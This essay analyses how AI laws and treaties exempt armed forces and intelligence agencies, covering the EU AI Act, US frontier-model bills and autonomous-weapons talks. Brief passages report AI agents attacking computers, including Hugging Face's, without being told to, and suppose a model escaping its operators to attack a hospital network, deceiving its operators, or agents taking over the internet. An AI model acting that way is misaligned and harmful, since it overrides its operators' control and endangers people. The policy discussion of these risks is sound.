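# Military and national security exemptions from AI bans and restrictions

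## What it means to exempt the military from an AI restriction

Laws that restrict artificial intelligence (AI) often exempt armed forces and intelligence services. For example, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, forbids employers to use software that infers workers' emotions from their faces, voices or way of typing, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop that used such a program to spot staff who feel angry with customers would break the law. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), this is true even if the supplier's terms of use prohibit that use. An army that used the same program to see which recruits feel fear in combat training would not break the Act, because none of its rules, including the ban on inferring emotions, apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence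 or national security purposes". The European Commission's own example of this exemption is live face recognition for an intelligence agency, but the same reasoning applies to the army's program.

An exemption is any provision or omission that leaves an actor or activity outside a restriction that would otherwise apply. For example, a rule addressed only to companies exempts a defence ministry without naming it. The exempt sector is the actors and uses outside the restriction (here the army and its recruit program), and the restricted sector is those the restriction binds (here the shop).

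The AI Act uses a scope exclusion, a clause under which a law does not apply at all to certain systems, actors or purposes. A waiver is narrower because it gives permission, case by case, to do what a rule forbids. Early in 2026, President Donald Trump told every US federal agency to stop using products from the AI company Anthropic. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, reportedly kept its access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model under a limited waiver (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Scope exclusions and waivers can both include a sunset clause, which ends a provision on a set date unless someone renews it.

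An exemption removes one restriction and leaves other laws in force. International humanitarian law still requires an army to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) makes this point about autonomous weapons.

### Three kinds of restriction

A ban on a use forbids people to do a particular thing with AI but does not prohibit the technology itself. The AI Act's prohibited practices are bans of this type, and they include certain kinds of social scoring and building face-recognition databases from pictures scraped indiscriminately from the internet. The Act does not cover research and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so a laboratory may build an emotion-recognition system and test it in-house without breaking the rule.

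When a ban on a use of AI exempts the military, the people who lose protection are almost entirely those on whom the military uses the system. A shop worker keeps the same protection even if army recruits lose it. The exemption could still affect civilians indirectly, because military customers give a supplier a reason to keep making the product, but the EU AI Act applies to a system made for the army once a police force borrows it. Civilian protection may be weaker in practice than the text suggests. The prohibitions became enforceable in August 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written a year after they first applied, records no announced enforcement. Employers and the army have different legal duties, but it is harder to say how much their practices differ.

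A ban or pause on development forbids anyone to make a certain kind of system, whatever its intended use. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed both in the US Congress in September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), their bill would ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks or that could plan the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most powerful systems below that threshold until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, applies the ban to every "person or entity". It does not mention the armed forces, and whether "entity" includes a federal department depends on the bill's definitions.

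One reason to ban a type of AI development is the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. If the armed forces were exempt from such a ban, a single military project could still cause this to happen. The system would endanger civilians and soldiers alike, even if a defence ministry had trained it.

An exemption also lets engineers, chips and money idled by a pause move to military work. The leakage rate is the share of activity stopped in the restricted sector that reappears in the exempt sector. If a pause halted 100 training runs at companies and 30 resumed under defence contracts, the leakage rate would be 30 percent and the real reduction 70 runs. How much leakage matters depends on the purpose of the pause. A pause meant to protect office jobs would still work fairly well with a military exemption, since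 armies do not sell office software. But a pause meant to keep a dangerous system from existing might fail completely, since the military could still build it.

Licensing and reporting duties allow an activity under certain conditions. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require the largest developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. According to Lau and colleagues, each violation could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Laws often identify frontier models by a compute threshold, which is the number of computing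 operations used in training above which a rule applies.

An exemption from a reporting duty deprives the civilian regulator of information. If a model fails inside a classified network and nobody has to report it, the regulator never learns of a flaw that the commercial version may share. An exemption from a licence removes the outside review before the model goes into service. Drafters can address the loss of reports by requiring that they go to someone else, a remedy they lack for a ban. A U.S. Senate bill does this for contractors that supply frontier models to the Defense Department. Its list of incidents includes any for which the Secretary finds timely notice necessary to protect national security or the department's operations.

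### Whom the exemption covers

Phrases such as "national security" tend to group together armed forces, intelligence agencies, police and private contractors. For example, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order rather than an exemption, addresses a "national security enterprise" made up of the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that serves "a national security role".

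These actors differ in whom they act on and who can see their work. Armed forces use AI mainly against foreign opponents and on their own personnel. Intelligence agencies work in secret, sometimes with information about their own country's residents, who seldom find out. Police deal with residents every day, and courts can review what they do. Contractors build or run systems for all of these bodies and often also sell to civilian customers.

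The AI Act's military and national security exemption depends on a system's purpose, not on who runs it. The Act still covers police work and the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. A private firm that runs live face recognition for an intelligence agency is exempt for that job, but bound by the Act if its next job is for a police force.

The line between intelligence work and police work is the hardest to maintain. The EU's Court of Justice treats preventing and punishing terrorism as national security, but police forces also prevent and investigate terrorist crimes, and the European Commission says the AI Act covers police protection against threats to public security. A counter-terrorism unit searching a crowd for one face could plausibly claim to be doing either kind of work. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* criticizes the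 Act for not addressing this overlap and predicts more legal uncertainty as a result.

An agency can also be exempt from a rule as a user of AI but have duties under it as an examiner. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit frontier models for voluntary government review before release. According to Lau and colleagues, it assigns the NSA and other bodies to develop the classified tests. A drafter who exempts the NSA by name should specify whether the exemption covers its use of AI, its work as an examiner, or both.

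### Dual use and commercial suppliers

A technology is dual use if it can serve both civilian and military purposes. Many older technologies are dual use, but *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) argues that the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually small in modern AI. Many of the military systems it surveys, using public data from 2019 to 2024, rely on models and tools from civilian research. One of its examples is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its targets and reportedly finds some of them by itself. Another is Defense Llama, which the US company Scale AI has demonstrated for command, targeting and report writing.

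The Lancet drone is clearly a military product, but general-purpose models are harder to classify. The same language model can summarise both intelligence reports and insurance claims, and nothing in the model marks it as military.

Armed forces now buy AI models from commercial laboratories. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that the US military used its models in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Talks on a longer deal failed at the end of February 2026 over limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which came from Anthropic and not from any AI statute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet good enough for such weapons and that surveillance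 law had not caught up with the technology. The government then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Amodei promised to contest the decision in court.

Because the military depends on commercial suppliers, the wording of an exemption matters a great deal when the restriction is a pause on development. If Congress paused frontier development but exempted "military use", the army could keep running the models it had, but the companies that make them would have to stop developing new ones, and the army would eventually get no new models unless the Pentagon trained its own. If Congress instead exempted "development for military purposes", a company with a defence contract could go on training a general-purpose model throughout the pause, which would restrict only what the company sold to other customers.

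### The reverse arrangement

Some agreements forbid military use but allow peaceful use. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, along with weapons designed to deliver them. Vaccine makers and military medical researchers can continue their work because the treaty permits protection against disease and attack. Like the AI Act, the convention distinguishes between uses by their purpose, but it prohibits hostile military purposes rather than exempting them.

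Proposed treaties on autonomous weapons would restrict the weapons but not civilian AI, even where a delivery drone and a weapon run the same image-recognition software. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the person who activated it may not know what it will strike, when, or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to prohibit those that humans cannot meaningfully control.

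States have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Nearly 100 countries had pushed for one, but decisions require every member's agreement and the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). An expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains.

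Even if that work succeeds, a civilian AI law with a military exemption and a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave some military AI uncovered. Israel's military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, Mother Jones reports. If an officer approves each strike, such a system is not an autonomous weapon, and the exemption puts it outside the civilian law too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to strict definitions for this reason. They would extend oversight to systems in which machine learning contributes, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a human supervises.

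### The position in late 2026

Proposals to slow or ban advanced AI now coexist with orders to speed up its military adoption, and in the United States the government backs the orders. The Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On the day of the bill's launch, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, Scripps News reports. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The White House's June memorandum directs military and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced commercial models to their staff "without delay". In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari again called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according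 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same month, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put that in a written statement after the talks.

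## Finding the exemption in a law or treaty

Searching a law for the word "military" finds only some of its exemptions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress on frontier models, has no clause about the armed forces, but its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes the lawful work of the entire federal government. Other exemptions depend on who is listed as owing a duty, on permission to keep a report secret, or on the text not mentioning the government at all.

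### Scope exclusions

The plainest form of exemption is a scope exclusion, such as the one in Article 2(3) of the AI Act. *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article and its recitals, shows that this paragraph contains several exclusions of different breadth. The best known covers AI systems with "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24, the explanatory passage on the same subject, omits the word "exclusively", but the article is the binding text.

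Another sentence in the paragraph protects "the competences of the Member States concerning national security", without the word "exclusively". An intelligence service whose system also does other work could therefore fail the "exclusively" test and still argue that the Act cannot affect its national security role. The paragraph also covers systems that stay outside the EU and only send results in. Normally the Act applies to a foreign supplier if someone in the EU uses its system's output. But if a contractor in Texas analyses satellite images on its own servers and sends a European defence ministry only a list of the vehicles it found, the Act does not apply.

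The military exclusions cover "AI systems". Other exclusions in Article 2, such as the one for scientific research, cover "AI systems or AI models". A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it. On a literal reading, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market for a defence ministry must still meet the Act's duties for models, even though the ministry's finished system is exempt. A government would probably reply that the sentence on national security competences is not limited to systems. A drafter can avoid this argument by stating whether the exemption covers models.

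The next paragraph of the Act exempts foreign public authorities that use AI in police and judicial cooperation with the EU, but only if they provide adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights. The military exclusion doesn't require such safeguards.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, treats defence and national security differently. Article 3 puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the treaty. For national security, a state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty, on the understanding that its national security activities still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions. A government may therefore choose whether to apply the treaty to its intelligence agencies, but it has accepted that condition on their activities even if it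 chooses not to. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it applies to companies through national law.

Many countries have exclusions of this kind, but it is hard to say how many. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules on general-purpose AI in jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the EU. It deliberately leaves out defence and national security instruments because AI laws frequently exempt those fields. The paper reports that exclusions comparable to the EU's recur across its sample, but it gives no number. Military rules are also often unpublished, and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist, so any count of them would have been incomplete.

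South Korea, one of the twenty, varies the EU's wording. Its AI Basic Act exempts AI developed and used solely for defence or national security, but only the AI that a presidential decree specifies. The government therefore has to put the exemption in writing before it takes effect, and outsiders can read the decree.

The survey also suggests that a defence ministry exempt from civilian rules in these places probably escapes only a few bans on particular uses and some non-binding guidance. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law. Prohibitions target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions requires developers to evaluate their models.

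### Exclusions inside a definition

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It came from a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that they split up the draft so that each part could go to the right committee. The bill keeps the draft's provisions on safety plans and incident reports, and it would require very large developers to hire licensed outside assessors.

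Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

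That phrase affects much of the rest of the bill. A safety plan is a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer need not plan for harm from lawful federal activity. Licensed assessors judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so they need not consider that harm either. The Secretary of Commerce may issue an emergency order against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but not against one whose only danger comes from lawful federal activity. These orders are the only way any federal official, including the President, may restrict a developer because of catastrophic risk. For any risk outside the definition, the government must rely on whatever other powers it has.

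Incident reporting is partly an exception. The bill lists loss of control of a model and theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces) as critical safety incidents, without reference to catastrophic risk. A developer that lost control of a model during a military exercise would therefore have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

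The exclusion's limits are unclear. Suppose the Pentagon uses a model in a lawful cyber operation that destroys $2 billion of an enemy's property. The exclusion plainly covers that damage because it comes from lawful federal activity. But if the model escapes its operators during the same operation and attacks a US hospital network, the government could argue that this risk also came from a lawful operation. The better reading is that it came from the model's own conduct, which nobody had authorized, but the text is ambiguous. A drafter who wants the narrower result could exclude only "harm that the Federal Government lawfully intends". The word "Federal" also means that a model built for an allied country's defence ministry is not covered.

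California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same exclusion in its definition of catastrophic risk. A state cannot regulate the federal government directly, so the clause mainly benefits developers, who need not plan for what their federal customers lawfully do. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The scope of this second exemption depends on what the Pentagon writes into its contracts. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also regulate frontier developers, and readers can check their definitions of the risk for a similar exclusion.

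A federal exclusion matters more if the same law stops states from filling the gap. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* that the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A state could then not require developers to plan for accidents in military use.

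This may change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. By 26 November Trahan had published a summary of the new version but not its text. Readers will have to check the definition again in the next draft.

### Limits on who and what a rule covers

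A rule can also exempt the military by applying only to other parties. The FRONTIER Act applies to a "frontier developer", which it defines as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or begun to. A company in California that sells a model to the Pentagon in Virginia almost certainly meets that test. A government laboratory that trains a model on its own computers, for its own use, probably does not, because US courts generally read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", a distinction the Supreme Court explained in *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001). The bill could therefore exclude every model that the government trains for itself, even though the phrase looks like routine constitutional language.

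The size tests have a similar effect. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, only a large frontier developer has to write a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. To count as large, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The licensed assessors are involved only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A government department has no revenue in the ordinary sense, and a specialist defence contractor might have too little revenue to reach the higher tier, however capable its model is.

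The definition of "deploy" contains another gap. A developer must publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Armed forces often buy prototypes to test them. A company could give them a frontier model for a long trial and would not have to publish a report until the trial became ordinary use.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July 2026, would require certain companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It covers a system only if the computing power for training cost more than $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These limits can exempt a ministry that builds a system for its own use, because it doesn't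 offer the system to others or earn anything from it. They can also exempt companies. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that breach, because the breach began in a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Officials can create an exemption when they apply the law. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act may restrict a model for particular people, purposes or uses. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore forbid a company to serve anyone except the armed forces, even though the statute contains no such exemption. The Secretary would have to publish the final order, but could redact it to protect national security.

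### Secrecy

A law can let a developer keep a military project from the public but still require a report to the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may delay publishing its report on a new model if the deployment is confidential for reasons of security or national security. The delay lasts until the developer deploys the model without confidentiality obligations, which may never happen if the model only ever serves a defence ministry. The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that the bill creates, by the time of the confidential deployment. This exemption is much smaller than the EU's because the project remains subject to oversight.

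To protect national security, developers may also redact the documents they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction, keep the removed text for at least five years and give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A stricter rule applies to the licensed assessors' reports, which are due at least every six months. The public version may leave out only what is reasonably necessary, and federal or participating state officials who think a redaction is too broad can have the Under Secretary review it.

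The bill's rules are less careful about which outsiders may see military material. An auditor, who checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan, may have to read documents on the premises without taking notes, for reasons that include national security. A licensed assessor, who judges whether the plan is good enough, has a right to unredacted records, and the developer may impose security rules on the assessor only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill has no provision for classified records, and existing secrecy law would probably prevent an assessor without a security clearance from seeing them. The assessor would then have to describe the missing access in the report. If drafters want assessments to include military work, they should require some assessors to hold clearances.

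Legislators can lose information in the same way. The Under Secretary's annual report to Congress on safety incidents must leave out anything that would compromise national security. The bill handles emergency orders better, because the notice to Congress may include a classified annex. A drafter could allow a classified annex to the incident report too.

### Silence

If a text contains no exemption, the reader still has to work out whether it binds the government. It is easy to conclude wrongly, after an incomplete search, that no exemption exists. In their survey, Schwab and colleagues recorded a rule as absent only after searching every type of official source for a jurisdiction, and otherwise marked the point as uncertain. The same care helps with a single bill, because press releases and summaries often leave out definitions.

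The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence is the most important example. The one-page summary and the launch statement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, both apply the ban to any "person or entity" and mention no military exemption. A reader could conclude that the ban also binds the Defense Department.

US law makes that less certain. Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the government unless the text or context shows otherwise. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court relied on this presumption to hold that a federal agency was not a "person" who could challenge a patent in certain proceedings at the Patent Office. "Entity" is broader and could include a department, but a court would look at the bill's definition of the word and the surrounding provisions.

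Those provisions suggest different answers to whether the ban would cover the military. Companies that break the ban would face what the Sanders and Casar summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Scripps News reports that they could lose the federal charter they would need to build advanced AI and have to surrender their technology for destruction. Congress would be unlikely to apply such a penalty to the Defense Department. But an official or a contractor's engineer could in principle face the prison terms of up to 20 years. Casar's remarks at the launch also support a wider reading. He said the aim was for "no one, anywhere" to build AI too powerful for humans to control, and an unwritten exception for the world's best-funded military would defeat that aim.

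The company in a defence project would be bound on either reading, but the department might not be. Sponsors who want to bind the department can remove the doubt by adding "including any department or agency of the United States" to the definition of "entity".

News reports are a poor guide to a bill's exact wording. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Sanders and Casar bill would require federal approval before a company could deploy an advanced system. Scripps News reports that it would require approval before a public release. The difference matters little for a chatbot, but only the first version would cover a model delivered to the Pentagon, because the company has deployed it without releasing it to the public.

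It is also unclear how two newer proposals would apply to the military. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, but not the legislative text. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises safety frameworks and incident reporting for "frontier labs" and does not mention the military. That omission is weak evidence about the eventual bill, because drafters often add exemptions late. According to Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Its effect on military models would therefore depend partly on whether delivery to a ministry counts as release.

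The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies needs no exemption because it imposes no legal duty, so a company could ignore it while working for the Pentagon without breaking the law. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

### One military model under nine texts

Suppose a very large company trains a frontier model under contract to a defence ministry, delivers it in secret and has no other customer for it. For the European texts, the ministry belongs to an EU member state, and for the American ones it is the Defense Department.

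| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The finished system is exempt; the model arguably is not | The military exclusion covers "AI systems" |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it | Exempt | National defence is outside its scope |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In a House committee; Trahan is reworking it | The company is covered, but its report can stay secret and it need not plan for risk from lawful federal activity | Definition of "catastrophic risk"; rule on confidential deployment |
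| California SB 53 | In force | The company is covered, with the same federal exclusion | Definition of "catastrophic risk"; clause on federal contracts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Exempt until the model earns $500 million in a year | Revenue test |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | The company is covered; the department may not be | "Person or entity" |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | The company is probably covered | Final text |
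| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December | Uncertain | Whether delivery counts as release |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No legal duty | No exemption necessary |

If the ministry trained the model itself, the European results would hardly change, because those exclusions depend on what the AI is for, but the American results would change a good deal. A government laboratory probably does not operate "in commerce", so it would not have to file even the confidential report under the FRONTIER Act. California could not regulate it, and the Kill Switch Act would not cover a system that the laboratory did not offer to anyone. The superintelligence ban would apply only if "entity" includes a federal department. A government that wanted less oversight would therefore have a reason to train its own models, although for now the Pentagon buys many of them from companies that these laws can cover.

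## Judging whether an exemption is justified

Whether legislators should exempt the armed forces depends mainly on the harm they want to prevent. There can be a good case for an exemption when the harm comes from how people use an AI system. The case is much weaker if the system's existence alone could cause the harm, because a military laboratory could cause the same disaster as a company.

### The calls to slow down and the Pentagon's answer

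In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked for slower progress, and the Pentagon refused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked computers, including Hugging Face's, that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him.

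Amodei's plan would slow development without stopping it. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. The first two steps apply to "frontier AI companies", so a laboratory run by a defence ministry would not be covered. Evaluators inside a company could still see the models it trains for the military, unless secrecy rules prevented it.

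US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race that the United States cannot lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, which cites Politico. On 23 September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top digital official, accepted that AI has risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports. The department took the same position in 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause and its then chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No", as *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports.

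These officials opposed the slowdown itself, and a military exemption would not fully satisfy them. Stanley said he wanted to take advantage of American AI companies' commercial dominance. The Pentagon would lose much of that benefit if those companies had to slow down while only its own projects continued.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, objected that the danger of a runaway AI applies to the Pentagon as much as to any other organisation. He said it can be very good at assessing risks but had so far avoided that responsibility, Népszava reports.

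### Arguments for an exemption

The EU exempted national security from its AI Act partly because its founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* shows that the Act relies on this clause. The clause explains why the EU did not write AI rules for French intelligence agencies, but it gives the French parliament no reason to leave them without rules, because the parliament has the power to regulate them. The US Congress has the same power over the American armed forces, which it funds and regulates.

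The argument has limits even within the EU, because the Court of Justice held in *Privacy International* (2020) that a government cannot escape EU law merely because a measure protects national security. The case concerned phone and internet companies that had to hand customers' data to British intelligence agencies, and the court applied EU law because the companies themselves were handing over the data. On the same basis, the EU could arguably have regulated companies that sell AI to intelligence agencies.

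For military and defence uses, the recital gives the further reason that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework", particularly for lethal force. This is convincing for a weapon that selects targets, because the laws of war govern whom an army may attack and how much harm to civilians is excessive. The AI Act is largely a product-safety law, written with hiring software and medical devices in mind.

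The reason is much less convincing for the army that scans its recruits for fear. The laws of war mostly protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and they have little to do with how an army treats its own healthy soldiers. They also don't require anyone to test whether a model deceives its operators during training. For intelligence agencies, the recital relies instead on their operational needs and on national rules, so the strength of the argument depends on what each country's rules contain.

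Applying the laws of war also requires establishing the facts. US lawmakers have asked the Pentagon whether AI played a part in a deadly strike on an Iranian school, The Record reports. Investigators will struggle to apply the law to a model's contribution if nobody recorded what it was. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised the department will use AI "within the laws governing the activities of the department", according to Air University, but most of those laws are older than modern AI.

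Secrecy is a good reason not to publish details of military systems. If a developer had to describe in public how well its model finds flaws in submarine software, foreign navies would read the description. But a law can require a confidential report instead, as the FRONTIER Act does. Each additional reader could leak the report, but a legislator can reduce that risk by limiting the number of readers. Secrecy is an even weaker argument against banning a use than against confidential reporting, since an army can obey a ban without telling anyone what else it does.

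American officials argue most often that rivals would ignore the rule. In September Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment concluded in March 2026 that China aims to replace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, as The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports. If a law stopped the US military from building a useful weapon that China remained free to build, it would put the United States at a disadvantage without giving China a reason to change its behaviour.

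How much a law would hurt the military depends on whether it restricts using current models or building new ones. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and argues that such a lead means little to armed forces, which need years to absorb a new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster. If Estes is right, a ban on using current models would hurt the Pentagon more than a pause on building new ones, which supports an exemption for military use much more than one for military development. A lead of a few months would matter more if AI now improves as quickly as Amodei believes, because models only months apart could then differ greatly.

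China might also accept some limits. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Chinese appear more interested in arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons or missile defence. That is one expert's impression, and it leaves open which limits China would accept. The Sanders and Casar bill would require the new AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home until such an agreement exists. Their objection applies to companies as much as to the army, so a legislator who accepts it has a reason to vote against the pause, but not to pause the companies and exempt the Pentagon.

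Defenders also need tools as good as the attackers'. The best current example is the NSA's continued use of Anthropic's Mythos model. NSA officials have argued that losing Mythos would make it much harder to find and fix flaws in US military systems, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on New York Times reporting. Attackers will search for the same flaws with whatever models they can get, so a rule that left the NSA with worse tools could make those systems less safe.

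However, the NSA also uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and a "national security" exemption would cover that work. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies also need to defend their networks, but a military exemption would not cover them. The need for defensive tools is therefore a better argument for exempting defensive security work, whoever does it, than for exempting the military.

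Some drafters would prefer no exemption but think their law would fail without one. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act excluded only military systems. National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU under Slovenia's presidency, then asked to exclude national security as well, according to EDRi's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022). The Act needed the Council's approval, so refusing the request might have caused the whole law to fail.

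The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows what such a compromise can achieve. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance but not underground ones. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept developing new warheads and tested them underground for another quarter of a century. The compromise was worth making for people who worried about fallout, but it disappointed those who hoped to end the arms race.

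A drafter who offers an exemption to win votes should check that it would win them. The Sanders and Casar bill remained in committee, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). The Republican majority has struggled to agree even on much milder rules, so exempting the Pentagon would probably not get the bill passed.

### Arguments against an exemption

A military exemption can leave the most serious uses of AI the least regulated. Under the AI Act's exemption, an army can use AI to choose bombing targets without meeting any of the Act's requirements for AI systems. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Debatable* that in the United States, Anthropic had to seek limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance through contract talks, while Hegseth wanted unfettered access to its Claude model.

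Robert Maginnis, who worked in the Pentagon for decades, argues in Fox News' *Pentagon's AI battle* that no private company should have a veto over how the United States defends itself. But he would keep a human involved in decisions to kill, and he opposes using AI to expand surveillance of American citizens. These limits are close to the ones Anthropic wanted. Maginnis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seem to disagree less about the limits than about who should set them. Congress could do so by law.

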